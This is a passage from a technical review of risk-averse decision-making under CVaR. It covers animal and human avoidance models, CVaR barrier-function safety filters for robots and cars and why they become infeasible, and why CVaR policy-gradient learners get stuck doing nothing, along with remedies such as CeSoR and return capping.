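Nested CVaR can be less cautious than static CVaR. *Exploring Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)* (Sui, Dayan and Lloyd, 2024) analyses a standard psychological test in which a player pumps up a virtual balloon. Each pump adds a little money, but a burst wipes out everything earned on that balloon, and the player can stop and cash in at any time. In simulations with at most eight pumps per balloon, the static agent stopped earlier than the nested one.

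With a 10% chance of a burst at each pump, a risk-neutral player uses all eight. At α = 50%, the static agent plans three pumps and the nested agent four or five. CVaR at this level can double the probability of a bad outcome. For a three-pump plan, static CVaR doubles the overall chance of a burst from 27% to 54%. Nested CVaR doubles the chance at each pump to 20%, which makes the overall chance 49%.

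The order reverses because a balloon can burst only once, so nested CVaR has no series of losses to add up and static CVaR cannot offset a burst with gains from other pumps. At α = 10% or below, both versions treat a burst on the first pump as certain, so a player who disliked pumping even slightly would not pump at all.

Gagne and Dayan consider a related case in which an agent receives a single reward if it survives a series of steps, each with a 5% chance of ending the run. At α = 10%, nested CVaR raises this chance to 50%. A reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth 0.60 to a risk-neutral agent but only 0.001 to the nested agent, so almost any penalty for moving keeps the nested agent where it is. The static agent values the reward at zero, because the overall chance of failure is 40% and the worst 10% of outcomes are therefore all failures.

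### Avoidance and anxiety in animals and people

Psychologists have used CVaR to describe anxious avoidance. In *Avoidant behavior and pathological worry as optimal policies and optimal offline planning*, Gagne and Dayan (2020) proposed that avoidance can be the best policy for someone with an exaggerated aversion to risk. They developed the idea in a 2022 paper, which also links worry and rumination to planning under a CVaR objective, according to Mahajan and Seymour's (2026) review, *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*. Mahajan and Seymour write that an anxious patient may be pursuing a pathological objective, or applying a maladaptive rule of thumb to a normal one.

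In the most detailed animal study, *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, Shen and Dayan (2025) fitted a nested CVaR model to earlier recordings of 26 mice in an arena with an unfamiliar, harmless object. All the mice began with cautious visits, keeping their tails behind them. Twelve "brave" mice later approached with their tails exposed, often at first and then less often. Five "intermediate" mice made the same switch but kept up their visits. Nine "timid" mice never made the switch.

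The model's null action is to stay in a safe "nest", which stands for everywhere away from the object. Visiting the object satisfies the mouse's curiosity, which recovers in the nest. But the mouse believes that a predator may catch it during a visit, and that the danger grows the longer it stays. A low α makes the mouse give this danger more weight, and when the danger outweighs its curiosity, the best choice is to stay in the nest. In the fitted model, timid mice have a lower α than brave ones and firmer beliefs that long visits are dangerous. The timid mice never stay long enough to learn that the object is harmless.

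Shen and Dayan could not separate aversion to risk from pessimistic beliefs. Strong risk aversion (a low α) with mildly pessimistic beliefs produces much the same behaviour as weaker risk aversion with more pessimistic ones. The model fitted equally well when they made every mouse risk-neutral (α = 1) and let only the beliefs vary, but it could not reproduce the full range of behaviour when they gave every mouse the same beliefs and let only α vary. Timid mice may simply expect more danger, so the data do not show that they are averse to risk.

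A comparison group gives further evidence that the fitted α may partly reflect what the mice believed about the object. Nine other mice met a familiar object in a new setting, and the eight brave ones had a higher fitted α than the brave mice in the main experiment. Shen and Dayan find this surprising if α is a stable trait. Longer experiments could help separate the two, since experience should correct the mice's beliefs but not change α.

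In comments the journal published with the paper, one referee called the model only a hypothesis, since the original experiment could not measure the internal states the model depends on. Shen and Dayan removed a passage from their abstract that linked the timid mice's behaviour to anxiety and depression.

In *Decision-Making, Pro-variance Biases and Mood-Related Traits*, Lin and Dolan (2024) studied people's risk preferences with an online card game. In each of eight blocks, participants chose 30 times between two decks and saw a card from both after every choice. In half of the blocks, the decks had the same mean but different spreads. People who ruminated more chose the more variable deck less often, with a correlation of −0.23 in both a first sample of 79 people and a second of 91. The matching result is reassuring, but the link accounts for only about 5% of the variation between people.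 When both decks were good, participants tended to prefer the more variable one, so they were not generally averse to risk.

Lin and Dolan's model learns the distribution of each deck and then values the deck by its lower or upper part, as CVaR does. Its risk parameter tracked people's choices better than the parameters of rival models. In a follow-up, *Habenula–ventral tegmental area functional coupling and risk aversion in humans*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 57 people play a similar game in a brain scanner and analysed data from 49 of them. Preference for the more variable deck was again weaker in people with higher anxiety scores (correlation −0.31). But the best-fitting of the models they compared assumes that people adjust their expectations by different amounts after good and bad surprises, and it has no tail measure.

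Suppose a deck pays 4 or 10 with equal probability, and a player reacts three times as strongly to disappointments as to pleasant surprises. The player's estimate settles at 5.5, below the true mean of 7, so a deck that always pays 7 looks better. The player looks risk-averse but is trying to choose the deck with the higher average, and has underestimated the average of the first deck.

Other accounts also explain avoidance without CVaR. Mahajan and Seymour describe a model by Zorowitz and colleagues in which an agent doubts that it will act well later, so fear spreads to situations far from the threat. *Anxiety-Like Behavioural Inhibition Is Normative under Environmental Threat-Reward Correlations* (2015) finds that holding back minimises losses in many natural environments, even for an animal that only maximises its expected utility. In *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational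 and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* (2023), people who found a task more anxiety-provoking gave less weight to rewards relative to punishments, although the correlation was only about −0.1 in each of two samples.

The card games also lack a null action, because participants must pick a deck every time. They measure people's taste for variability, and someone who prefers the steadier deck might still be happy to play. The balloon task lets players decline to act, but Sui and colleagues only simulated it and left fitting their model to human players for later work.

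## Why can more risk aversion make a safety constraint impossible to meet?

So far, risk aversion has changed how a controller scores its actions. Many robots instead use it in a safety constraint, which rules out every action that is too risky. The controller then picks the best action that remains. The smaller α is, the more actions the constraint rules out, and at some point there may be none left, not even standing still, which makes the problem infeasible.

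### Barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, measures a system's margin of safety. It could be the gap in metres between a robot and the nearest person, with a negative value meaning a collision. The constraint makes the robot keep at least a set share η of its present margin at the next step:

h(x′) ≥ ηh(x), where 0 ≤ η < 1

With η = 0.8, a robot 4 m from a wall may come no closer than 3.2 m in the next step and 2.56 m in the step after that. It can keep approaching the wall but never reaches it.

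Engineers usually put the constraint in a safety filter. Another controller, which may ignore safety, proposes an action, and the filter chooses the permitted action closest to it. If the proposed action already satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged.

If people move unpredictably, the next margin is random. Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames (2020), in *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions*, therefore apply the constraint to its CVaR:

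CVaR_α(h(x′)) ≥ ηh(x)

A larger margin is better, so CVaR here is the average over the lowest fraction α of possible margins. In a simulation of a two-legged robot avoiding obstacles, the robot entered the unsafe area under a risk-neutral barrier constraint but stayed out under the CVaR constraint.

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the nested CVaR of the margin never becomes negative, provided that every state has an available action that satisfies the constraint. According to *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026), no general method produces a barrier function that meets this condition when the controls have limits, and engineers often use barrier functions that aren't guaranteed to meet it.

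### Running out of clearance

Suppose a robot is about to pass a pedestrian, and the gap between them after the next step is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If the robot goes straight, the mean gap is 0.6 m. A sidestep increases the mean gap by the sidestep's length, which can be at most 0.6 m, so the largest mean gap the robot can reach is 1.2 m. With η = 0, the constraint requires the CVaR of the gap to be at least zero.

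For a Gaussian margin with mean μ and standard deviation σ, *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) gives the formula

CVaR_α = μ − κσ, where κ = φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the corresponding cumulative distribution function. The robot therefore needs a mean clearance of at least κσ.

| α | Mean clearance needed | Permitted sidesteps | Chance of collision at that clearance |
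|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 m | 0 to 0.60 m | 21% |
| 10% | 0.88 m | 0.28 to 0.60 m | 4.0% |
| 5% | 1.03 m | 0.43 to 0.60 m | 2.0% |
| 2.1% | 1.20 m | 0.60 m only | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1.33 m | none | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.68 m | none | 0.04% |

The set of permitted sidesteps can only shrink as α falls. The average of the worst 1% of gaps is never larger than the average of the worst 5%, so any sidestep that passes at 1% also passes at 5%. The filter chooses the shortest permitted sidestep, so lowering α at first makes the robot move further out of the way. At about 2.1% only the longest sidestep is left, and below that no sidestep meets the constraint.

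The constraint at α = 1% is stricter than a 1% limit on the chance of collision. A full sidestep leaves a 0.8% chance of collision, so it would meet that limit. The limit is a constraint on VaR and requires a mean clearance of only 1.16 m.

A positive η raises the requirement by ηh(x). If the current gap is 0.4 m and η is 0.5, the robot needs 1.23 m at α = 5%, so this constraint has no solution either.

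Unlike in neurotic breakdown, every sidestep still has a finite score, and the longest one still scores best. The constraint can't be met only because even that score falls short of the threshold.

### Brakes, crowds and noise

Actuator limits can make a constraint infeasible even without noise. Xu and colleagues describe a car approaching a stopped vehicle. In their simulations, cars drive at up to 50 km/h, brake at up to 6 m/s² and choose a new action every 0.1 s. At top speed, such a car covers 1.4 m per step and needs 16 m to stop. With η = 0.8, the constraint allows the gap to shrink by a fifth per step, so it doesn't require braking until the gap is below 7 m, when the car can no longer avoid a collision.

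In this example, a stricter constraint solves the problem. If η is at least about 0.96, the car starts to brake 32 m away, twice its stopping distance, and can satisfy the constraint until it stops. Braking early keeps later steps feasible, whereas a strict constraint that takes effect only at close range may be impossible to meet by then.

Crowds add more constraints, and there may be no action that satisfies all of them, even when each can be satisfied separately. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives a test for constraints that are linear in the action. The test checks weighted sums of the constraints in which the action cancels out. The constraints conflict exactly when one of these sums is impossible to satisfy.

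Suppose the robot walks between two people, with mean gaps of 0.6 m on one side and 1.8 m on the other, and needs a clearance r from each. If it moves a distance u away from the nearer person, the constraints are 0.6 + u ≥ r and 1.8 − u ≥ r. Adding them gives 2.4 ≥ 2r, so r can be at most 1.2 m. The robot can therefore satisfy both constraints at α = 5% but not at 1%, even with better actuators.

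Crowding can also lower the α that applies to each person. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed total risk budget among the obstacles nearest to the robot. If a 5% budget were divided equally among five people, each would get 1%, and the robot would need to stay at least 1.33 m from each person.

Unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, makes the required clearance grow without limit as α approaches 0. If the gap always stayed within three standard deviations of its mean, a clearance of 1.5 m would satisfy the constraint at every α. Ahmadi and colleagues assume a finite list of possible disturbances, which also limits the required clearance.

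Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, note that no controller can keep a system safe forever under unbounded noise, so a designer can only promise safety with some probability over a finite number of steps. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, derive such bounds from a condition on the mean margin. Under the condition that Mestres and colleagues use, promising 95% safety over 100 steps requires keeping the chance of violation at each step to at most 0.05%. In the example, this takes a mean clearance of 1.64 m, so a robot that can meet a 5% limit for one step cannot meet the same limit over the full 100 steps, or ten seconds.

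The required safety distance also grows when the designer doesn't know the shape of the noise distribution. If only the mean and variance are known, the formula in Mestres and colleagues requires 2.18 m to keep the chance of collision in one step below 5%, compared with 0.82 m if the noise is known to be Gaussian. They describe controllers based on CVaR as often quite conservative in practice, but a guarantee that must hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance can require an even larger distance.

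Designers can sometimes rule out conflicts in advance. For linear systems with linear safety limits, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that certify a filter has a solution throughout a region of states.

### Raising α until a solution appears

A fixed α has to suit both an empty room and a crowded one. In *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) let α vary instead. At every step, their controller tries a list of values and uses the smallest α that leaves a permitted action, up to a fixed ceiling of 50%.

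In the clearance example, this rule would give an α of about 2.1% and a full sidestep. With a finely spaced list, the smallest workable α leaves the robot almost no choice of action, so safety alone determines what it does until it has more room. A coarser list of 1%, 5% and 10% would give an α of 5% and a sidestep of 0.43 m, which keeps the robot closer to its intended path but more than doubles the chance of collision.

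Wang and colleagues also enlarge the required distance when the robot and an obstacle are heading towards each other. This "dynamic zone" can double the square of the safety distance and makes the robot turn away earlier. Since part of the zone is only a buffer, they allow α to go above 50% inside it, by an amount calculated to preserve the guarantee for the real distance.

They tested the method in a simulated 12 m by 12 m space with five moving obstacles that avoided one another but ignored the robot. Along each axis, the obstacles moved at up to 1.2 m/s, while the robot could move at up to 2 m/s and accelerate at up to 3 m/s². The noise in the obstacles' predicted positions had a standard deviation of 5 cm and never exceeded 15 cm. A run counted as feasible only if the robot had a permitted action at every step, and as a success if it also reached its goal. The main comparison used 120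 arrangements of the obstacles.

| Choice of α | Barrier | Feasible runs | Successes | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1% | plain distance | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Fixed at 99% | plain distance | 68.3% | 57.5% | 10.8% |
| Adaptive | plain distance | 100% | 85.9% | 13.3% |
| Fixed at 1% | dynamic zone | 68.9% | 68.1% | 0.7% |
| Fixed at 99% | dynamic zone | 79.3% | 74.1% | 5.2% |
| Adaptive | dynamic zone | 100% | 91.7% | 5.8% |

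With α fixed at 1% and a plain distance barrier, only one of 120 runs stayed feasible. The collision rate of zero in that row is not evidence of safety. In every row with a fixed α, successes and collisions add up to the feasible runs, so the table apparently leaves out any collision that followed an infeasible step.

Risk aversion was not the only cause of infeasibility. At α = 99%, where the controller is almost risk-neutral, about a third of the runs with the plain barrier still became infeasible. Adding the dynamic zone at α = 1% raised the share of feasible runs from 0.8% to 68.9%, about as much as raising α to 99% did. As in the car example, reacting earlier kept later steps feasible.

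The adaptive controller was feasible in every run, but its safety guarantee is only as strong as the risk ceiling allows. At α = 50%, a constraint on a Gaussian margin permits a 21% chance of violation in a single step. The low collision rate in simulation therefore came from how the robot happened to behave, and the theorem guarantees much less. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be no solution even at the ceiling, particularly when obstacles move.

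*DiffCVaR*, from the same research group, supports that warning with a harder test. It put 20 obstacles in the same space, some of which could move as fast as the robot, and used a robot that had to turn before it could change direction. Over 500 runs, the 2025 adaptive method succeeded in 52.0% and collided in the rest. Two simpler methods did slightly better: a CVaR constraint with a fixed α succeeded in 54.6% of runs, and an ordinary barrier constraint that ignored the noise succeeded in 57.0%. The paper attributes the collisions to infeasibility, which left the robot without an evasive action.

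The new method in *DiffCVaR* learns the proposed action, the risk level for each obstacle and an extra safety distance, and succeeded in 97.0% of runs. When the researchers fixed both the risk levels and the extra distance, success fell to 84.8%. Learning only the risk levels raised it to 85.4%, while learning only the distance raised it to 92.0%. Here, learning the safety distance raised success more than learning the risk levels did, whereas in the 2025 study adapting α helped more than the dynamic zone. The simulator told the controller the exact distribution of the noise, which a real robot would have to estimate. (An agent that learns under a constraint may also fail to find a permitted action that does exist, as the next section explains.)

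### A budget for bad steps

Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025), in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, keep α at 5% but apply the CVaR constraint only when danger builds up. Their simulated car normally uses an ordinary barrier constraint that ignores measurement noise and that the car may violate slightly. A monitor counts a step as bad unless it satisfies the constraint with a surplus of at least 1 unit. One version of the controller switches to the CVaR constraint as soon as one of the last five steps is bad. The other switches only if the solver also reports that the ordinary problem is infeasible.

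The surplus from good steps offsets the shortfall from bad ones. Four good steps add at least 4 units, which shrink to 3.8 as the earlier surplus fades. If the car starts out safe, one bad step can therefore fall short of the constraint by up to 3.8 units and the car will still be safe at the end of the five steps.

Chang and colleagues simulated 1,500 encounters with one to three pedestrians. The table shows the 300 runs with the greatest uncertainty, in which a pedestrian could be up to 5 m from the measured position along each axis. The last two columns cover only successful runs.

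| Constraint | Successes | Mean closest distance | Infeasible steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with violations allowed | 67% | 6.3 m | 11.9% |
| CVaR at all times | 98% | 11.3 m | 15.2% |
| CVaR with adaptive α | 84% | 7.3 m | 17.8% |
| Budget, switching on infeasibility | 94% | 7.1 m | 15.8% |
| Budget, switching on any bad step | 96% | 8.3 m | 16.1% |

The strict CVaR constraint had the highest success rate. This seems to contradict the results of Wang and colleagues at α = 1%, but the car had more room than the crowd robot, and the two studies count infeasibility differently. The car kept almost twice the desired 5.8 m from pedestrians, and its caution led mainly to detours. In the crowd simulation, a single infeasible step disqualified a run, whereas successful runs in the car study contained many. Some of those steps may have had a solution, because a solver often returns the same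 result when it runs out of time as when it finds a real conflict.

The budget shortened detours but lowered the success rate by a few points. In a separate test with the same settings, the CVaR constraint was active in only about 1% to 3% of steps. The 84% result for adaptive α is weak evidence about the 2025 crowd method, because Chang and colleagues left out its dynamic zone.

Their guarantee assumes that no step falls short by more than 3.8 units, but in some states every available action may fall short by more than that. Chang and colleagues note that switching controllers doesn't help if the car is already outside the safe set and no available action can bring it back.

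### When the solver returns no action

A robot has to do something at every step, even if its filter finds no permitted action. The most common remedy is a slack variable, s ≥ 0, which lets the constraint fall short at a price. In the clearance example, the filter would choose the sidestep u and the slack s to minimise

u² + ρs², subject to 0.6 + u + s ≥ κσ

where ρ is the weight of the penalty. This problem always has a solution. However, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains, the safety guarantee holds only while the slack is zero, and a positive slack does not prove that the original constraint was infeasible. At α = 5% and ρ = 10, the filter chooses a sidestep of 0.39 m and a slack of 0.04 m, although a sidestep of 0.43 m would have satisfied the constraint in full.

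The weight matters even more when there is no solution. At α = 1%, a weight of 10 gives the full sidestep and a 0.8% chance of collision. A weight of 1 gives a sidestep of only 0.37 m and a 2.7% chance, because the filter still trades safety against staying close to the proposed action. A very strict constraint with slack can therefore make a robot less cautious than a looser constraint without slack.

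The second remedy is a backup controller, which for a car usually means full braking. Xu and colleagues distinguish braking that the filter has checked beforehand from an emergency stop that begins only when the filter fails. The emergency stop is not guaranteed to be safe, because the car may already be too close. Their filter permits an action only if all the cars could still brake safely to a standstill afterwards. If the cars start in a state where they can all do this, braking is always permitted, so the problem never becomes infeasible.

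The tests used simulated cars with deliberately unsafe driving policies, at a roundabout and an intersection. Without a filter, the cars had 1.39 collisions per kilometre. Five filters that checked only one step ahead reduced this to between 0.25 and 1.22. Those filters needed slack in 18% to 59% of steps, and all their collisions followed an infeasible step. The filter that checked the whole braking path had no collisions in 60 runs and used the backup 3.3 times per 1,000 vehicle-steps. A simpler scheme that applied the backup whenever a proposed action failed the check also avoided all collisions, but used the backup 65.7 times per 1,000 vehicle-steps.

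The proof assumes that every vehicle runs the filter, shares its route without delay and moves exactly as the model predicts. Pedestrians do none of this. A robot that stops in front of a moving person can still be part of a collision, so braking in a crowd does not carry the same guarantee. (Robots also stop in crowds when they could move safely, which is a separate problem.)

*Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control* (Brüdigam, Gaßmann and colleagues, 2020) makes a more general objection to fixed fallbacks. When a risk constraint has no solution, the controller should take the safest action available, which may not be full braking or another standard recovery strategy. Suppose the robot in the example would have a mean clearance of 0.6 m if it carried on, 0.9 m if it braked and 1.2 m if it sidestepped. The chances of collision are 11.5%, 3.6% and 0.8%.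 At α = 1% the constraint forbids all three, and the solver's report of infeasibility does not distinguish between them. A robot that brakes by default is more than four times as likely to collide as one that sidesteps.

Brüdigam and colleagues therefore remove the threshold. Their controller first finds the actions with the lowest probability of violating the safety distance at the next step, then chooses the one that best serves its task. They prove that, for linear systems with bounded noise, this problem stays feasible if it is feasible at the start. The controller pursues its task using risk-free actions if there are any, and otherwise minimises the risk even if the task suffers.

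The probability of a collision is only one way to rank forbidden actions. Suppose the robot can also follow close behind someone who walks steadily, with a mean gap of 0.4 m and a standard deviation of 0.18 m. The chance of collision is 1.3%, which is higher than for the sidestep, but the CVaR at α = 1% is better, at −0.08 m compared with −0.13 m. A controller that minimises the probability of collision would sidestep, while one that minimises slack would follow the walker. Neither criterion includes the speed of the impact, which may matter more to the person.

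## Why do some risk-averse learners fail to find a safe way to act?

A learning agent has to find a good policy by trial and error and then learn from it. Methods that train only on the worst episodes can prevent the agent from learning from a good policy it has found. The agent may then settle on doing nothing useful, even though a better policy exists by its own risk measure. This looks from outside like the correct inaction described earlier, but the training method causes it.

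### The Guarded Maze

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a small test called the Guarded Maze. An agent starts at a random point in the lower-left quarter of an 8-by-8 room and moves one unit per step, with a little noise. It earns 16 points if it reaches a target and loses 1 point for each of the first 32 steps. The episode ends after at most 160 steps.

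Two paths lead to the target. The short one crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard is present and charges a toll drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32. The agent observes only its own location, so it can't tell whether the guard is there.

The toll averages 6.4 points per crossing over all episodes. The extra steps on the long path lose more points than that, so a risk-neutral agent takes the short one. With α = 5%, the agent instead compares the paths by their worst 5% of episodes. The toll exceeds t with probability 0.2 exp(−t/32), which equals 5% at t = 44. Tolls above 44 exceed it by 32 on average, so the toll averages about 76 points in the worst 5% of short-path episodes.

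The short path takes about six steps, so its worst episodes return about 16 − 6 − 76 = −66. An agent that wanders without reaching the target or the guard returns −32 every time. The long path takes about 14 steps and returns about 2. Wandering therefore has a better CVaR than the short path, and the long path has a much better CVaR than either.

Greenberg and colleagues trained several kinds of agent in this maze.

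| Training method | Mean return | CVaR of return, α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Risk-neutral distributional learning | 3 | −73 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CVaR distributional learning | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR (their method) | 2 | −7 |

The two CVaR learners in the middle of the table ended up wandering. Measured by CVaR, wandering scored better than the short path but 25 points worse than the policy CeSoR found. The distributional learner failed in the same way as the policy gradient, so the problem affects more than one family of algorithms.

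Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Return Capping* that the cap on step penalties makes this trap harder to escape. Without the cap, an agent that wandered for the whole episode would lose about 160 points, and even the short path would look better. Even with the cap, the short path scores better than wandering once α is above about 15%, so a less cautious learner would at least have a reason to head for the target.

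### Blindness to success

The CVaR policy gradient keeps only the episodes whose return R is at or below the α-quantile q, and weights each by R − q. In the maze, Greenberg and colleagues used batches of 400 episodes, so with α = 5% the worst 20 determined each update.

At the start of training, the agent moved almost at random. About 70% of episodes reached the target by the short path and about 10% by the long one. The worst episodes were those with a heavy toll, so the learner correctly moved away from the guard. The share of long-path episodes then rose to as much as half of a batch by around the 15th update. But none of those successful episodes were among the worst 5%, so they didn't influence the policy. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success."

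After about ten updates, all of the worst 20 episodes in most batches were wandering ones, with a return of −32. The quantile q was then −32 as well, so R − q was zero for every episode the learner kept, and the gradient vanished. By the 30th batch, about 90% of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard. (The policy could still change because the optimiser used momentum, which carries each update partly in the direction of earlier ones. Here, the earlier updates had favoured wandering.)

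The gradient vanishes because the objective itself is flat, not because the estimate is poor. Suppose every episode either fails with a return of −32 or takes the long path with a return of 2.

| Share of episodes that succeed | Mean return | CVaR, α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −28.6 | −32 |
| 50% | −15 | −32 |
| 90% | −1.4 | −32 |
| 95% | 0.3 | −32 |
| 97% | 1.0 | −18.4 |
| 99% | 1.7 | −4.8 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 |

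Raising the success rate from 10% to 95% doesn't change the CVaR at α = 5%, because the worst 5% of episodes are still all failures. A learner that follows the slope of CVaR therefore gets no signal to succeed more often until it already succeeds more than 95% of the time. At α = 1% that threshold rises to 99%, so greater risk aversion widens the range of success rates over which CVaR is flat.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that a learner in this position is very unlikely to escape. They say that a policy has a β-tail barrier if the worst fraction β of its returns are all equal. If β is larger than α, the probability that the learner escapes within n updates, using batches of N episodes, is at most

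n exp(−2N(β − α)²)

The proof first bounds the chance that a single update changes the policy. The gradient can be nonzero only if the batch's α-quantile lies above the barrier, which requires at least a fraction 1 − α of the episodes to beat the barrier's return. On average, at most a fraction 1 − β do. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average can stray from its expected value, limits the chance of reaching 1 − α to exp(−2N(β − α)²). If the batch falls short, the policy does not change, so the next batch comes from the same distribution and the same bound applies. Adding the bounds over n updates gives the factor n.

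With α = 5%, β = 25% and N = 400, the chance of escape within a million updates is below one in ten million. The barrier in the maze was much wider, at about 90%. For narrow barriers, however, the theorem's bound is weak. At β = 10%, the bound is 13.5% for one update, and after eight updates it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

The bound also shows why two common fixes don't work. Larger batches, which engineers often use to reduce noise in the gradient, make escape less likely here because escape depends on an unrepresentative batch, and those become rarer as batch size grows. Starting from a trained risk-neutral policy doesn't help in the maze either, because that policy takes the short path and rarely produces examples of the long one.

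The deadlock occurs only when failed episodes have exactly equal returns. If their returns differed slightly, the learner could still improve the worst of them, though it would continue to ignore its successes. The standard convergence proofs for CVaR gradients assume that returns vary continuously, which rules out such ties. Ties are common in practice, since any task with a time limit and a fixed penalty per step gives the same return to every episode that times out.

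### A gentle start and harder tests

CeSoR, the method of Greenberg and colleagues, makes two changes, the first of which is a schedule for the level of risk aversion, α. The learner starts with α close to 100%, where it uses every episode, and lowers α steadily until it reaches the target after 80% of training. In the maze, with 250 updates and a target of 5%, α is 52.5% at update 100 and reaches 5% at update 200.

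This schedule fails on its own. While the level is high, the learner is nearly risk-neutral and learns to take the short path. When the level falls, it can learn to avoid the guard again, but by then it no longer tries the long path.

The second change is to make the training conditions harder. A separate program, the sampler, controls the average toll and the chance that the guard is present. After each batch, it finds the episodes with the lowest returns and shifts both settings towards the values that produced them. The sampler isn't programmed with the meaning of the settings, so it has to learn which direction is bad. A fifth of each batch still comes from the original maze, in case the dangerous conditions change as the agent improves.

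The sampler also fails on its own, because a learner that keeps only the worst episodes still can't learn from its successful ones. With both changes, the agent can learn from its long-path episodes while meeting a guard that is frequent and expensive enough to make the short path look bad.

CeSoR gives less weight to episodes from the conditions it has made more common. Exact weights would, on average, cancel the effect of training on harder conditions, but the program limits the weights to between 1/5 and 5, so the heaviest tolls still count for more than they should. Greenberg and colleagues introduced this limit for numerical stability, and it is probably one reason the early phase stays cautious.

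CeSoR also did well on two less artificial tasks, both with α = 1%. In a driving game where the agent had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it, CeSoR reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the other learners. It kept a larger distance and braked and accelerated less often than the risk-neutral driver, which had rare accidents. The standard CVaR learner did worse than the risk-neutral one even when judged by CVaR.

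In the other task, the agent rented servers to handle user requests, with a sudden peak in demand about once every 72 hours.

| Training method | Servers kept running by default |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 4 |
| CeSoR | 5 |
| Standard CVaR gradient | 8 |

CeSoR added servers when a peak came, while the standard CVaR learner paid for eight servers at all times. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 17% lower and its average cost was 33% lower. A batch of 400 one-hour episodes contains five or six peaks on average, but at α = 1% the standard learner uses only the worst four episodes. It would therefore rarely learn from an ordinary hour, in which the extra servers are wasted. In this case, blindness to success led the learner to pay for too many servers rather than to stop acting.

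CeSoR's main limitation is that it requires control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

### Borrowing from a risk-neutral policy

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, avoid the need to control the environment. They note that in many tasks caution matters in only a few states. A driver on an empty motorway, for example, can behave just like a risk-neutral one. Their agent therefore mixes two policies:

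π(u|x) = w(x) π′(u|x) + (1 − w(x)) πⁿ(u|x)

Here πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and the weight w(x), between 0 and 1, sets how often the agent uses π′ in state x. The CVaR gradient trains π′ and w. In most of the tests, a separate method trains πⁿ on all the stored episodes, including the successful ones. Because πⁿ often reaches the goal, fewer episodes tie for the worst return, and the CVaR gradient is less likely to vanish.

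A test of the idea used a smaller maze with α = 10%, where the dangerous cell gives a random reward with a standard deviation of 30 and the safe path takes 11 steps. The standard CVaR gradient was zero most of the time, and the agent failed to learn a reasonable policy. The mixture agent, which had a ready-made risk-neutral policy for this maze, learned the safe path. It relied on π′ mainly near the start, where the agent has to turn away from the short path. After that, the risk-neutral policy already leads towards the target.

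Luo and colleagues also tested two simulated walking robots, one with two legs and one with four. Each robot earned rewards for moving away from its starting point in either direction, but the rewards were very noisy on one side. Both robots stayed close to the start when trained with the standard CVaR gradient, but walked away from the noisy side when trained with the mixture. Each update used 15 episodes with α = 20%, so the standard learner used only the three worst episodes.

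The method depends on the two policies agreeing in most states. Mead and colleagues tested it on a simulated spacecraft that could land on either side of a pad. Landing on the right gave an extra reward with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 100, which raises the average return but makes the worst outcomes worse. The risk-neutral and risk-averse policies therefore steer in opposite directions, and the mixture of policies ended up as risk-neutral as its risk-neutral component.

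### Capping good returns instead of discarding them

Mead and colleagues keep every episode but cap the return each one can contribute. Their learner maximises the average of min(R, C), where R is the episode's return and C is the cap. If C equals the α-quantile of the returns under the best CVaR policy, the policy that maximises this average also maximises CVaR.

The running-budget formula from earlier explains this. The capped return min(R, C) equals C − max(C − R, 0), so maximising its average minimises the average shortfall below C, which is the inner problem of the CVaR formula with the budget fixed at its best value. Every episode now contributes to the update, and in the maze, an episode that reaches the target scores better than one that wanders, as long as the cap is above −32.

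The right cap is unknown at the start, so the program estimates it from the quantile of recent returns. If most episodes return −32, the estimated cap is also −32, every higher return counts as −32, and the gradient vanishes again. To prevent this, Mead and colleagues set a minimum for the cap, slightly above the score of a policy that does nothing.

In a version of the Guarded Maze without the limit on step penalties, all six runs with return capping found the long path, while none of the six runs with the standard CVaR gradient reached the target. A stronger baseline, which applied the widely used gradient method PPO to the worst 5% of episodes, found the long path in two runs and the short path in one, and failed to reach the target in the other three.

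In the mazes, setting the minimum to the theoretically correct cap surprisingly worked worse than setting it near the do-nothing score. A high cap rewards fast arrivals, so the learner tended to settle on the short path past the guard. Under a low cap, all arrivals count about the same, so the learner has time to discover the long path before the number of steps matters. In the spacecraft task, the low minimum was unreliable, and finding a good one required first training a risk-neutral policy, which took 400,000 extra steps.

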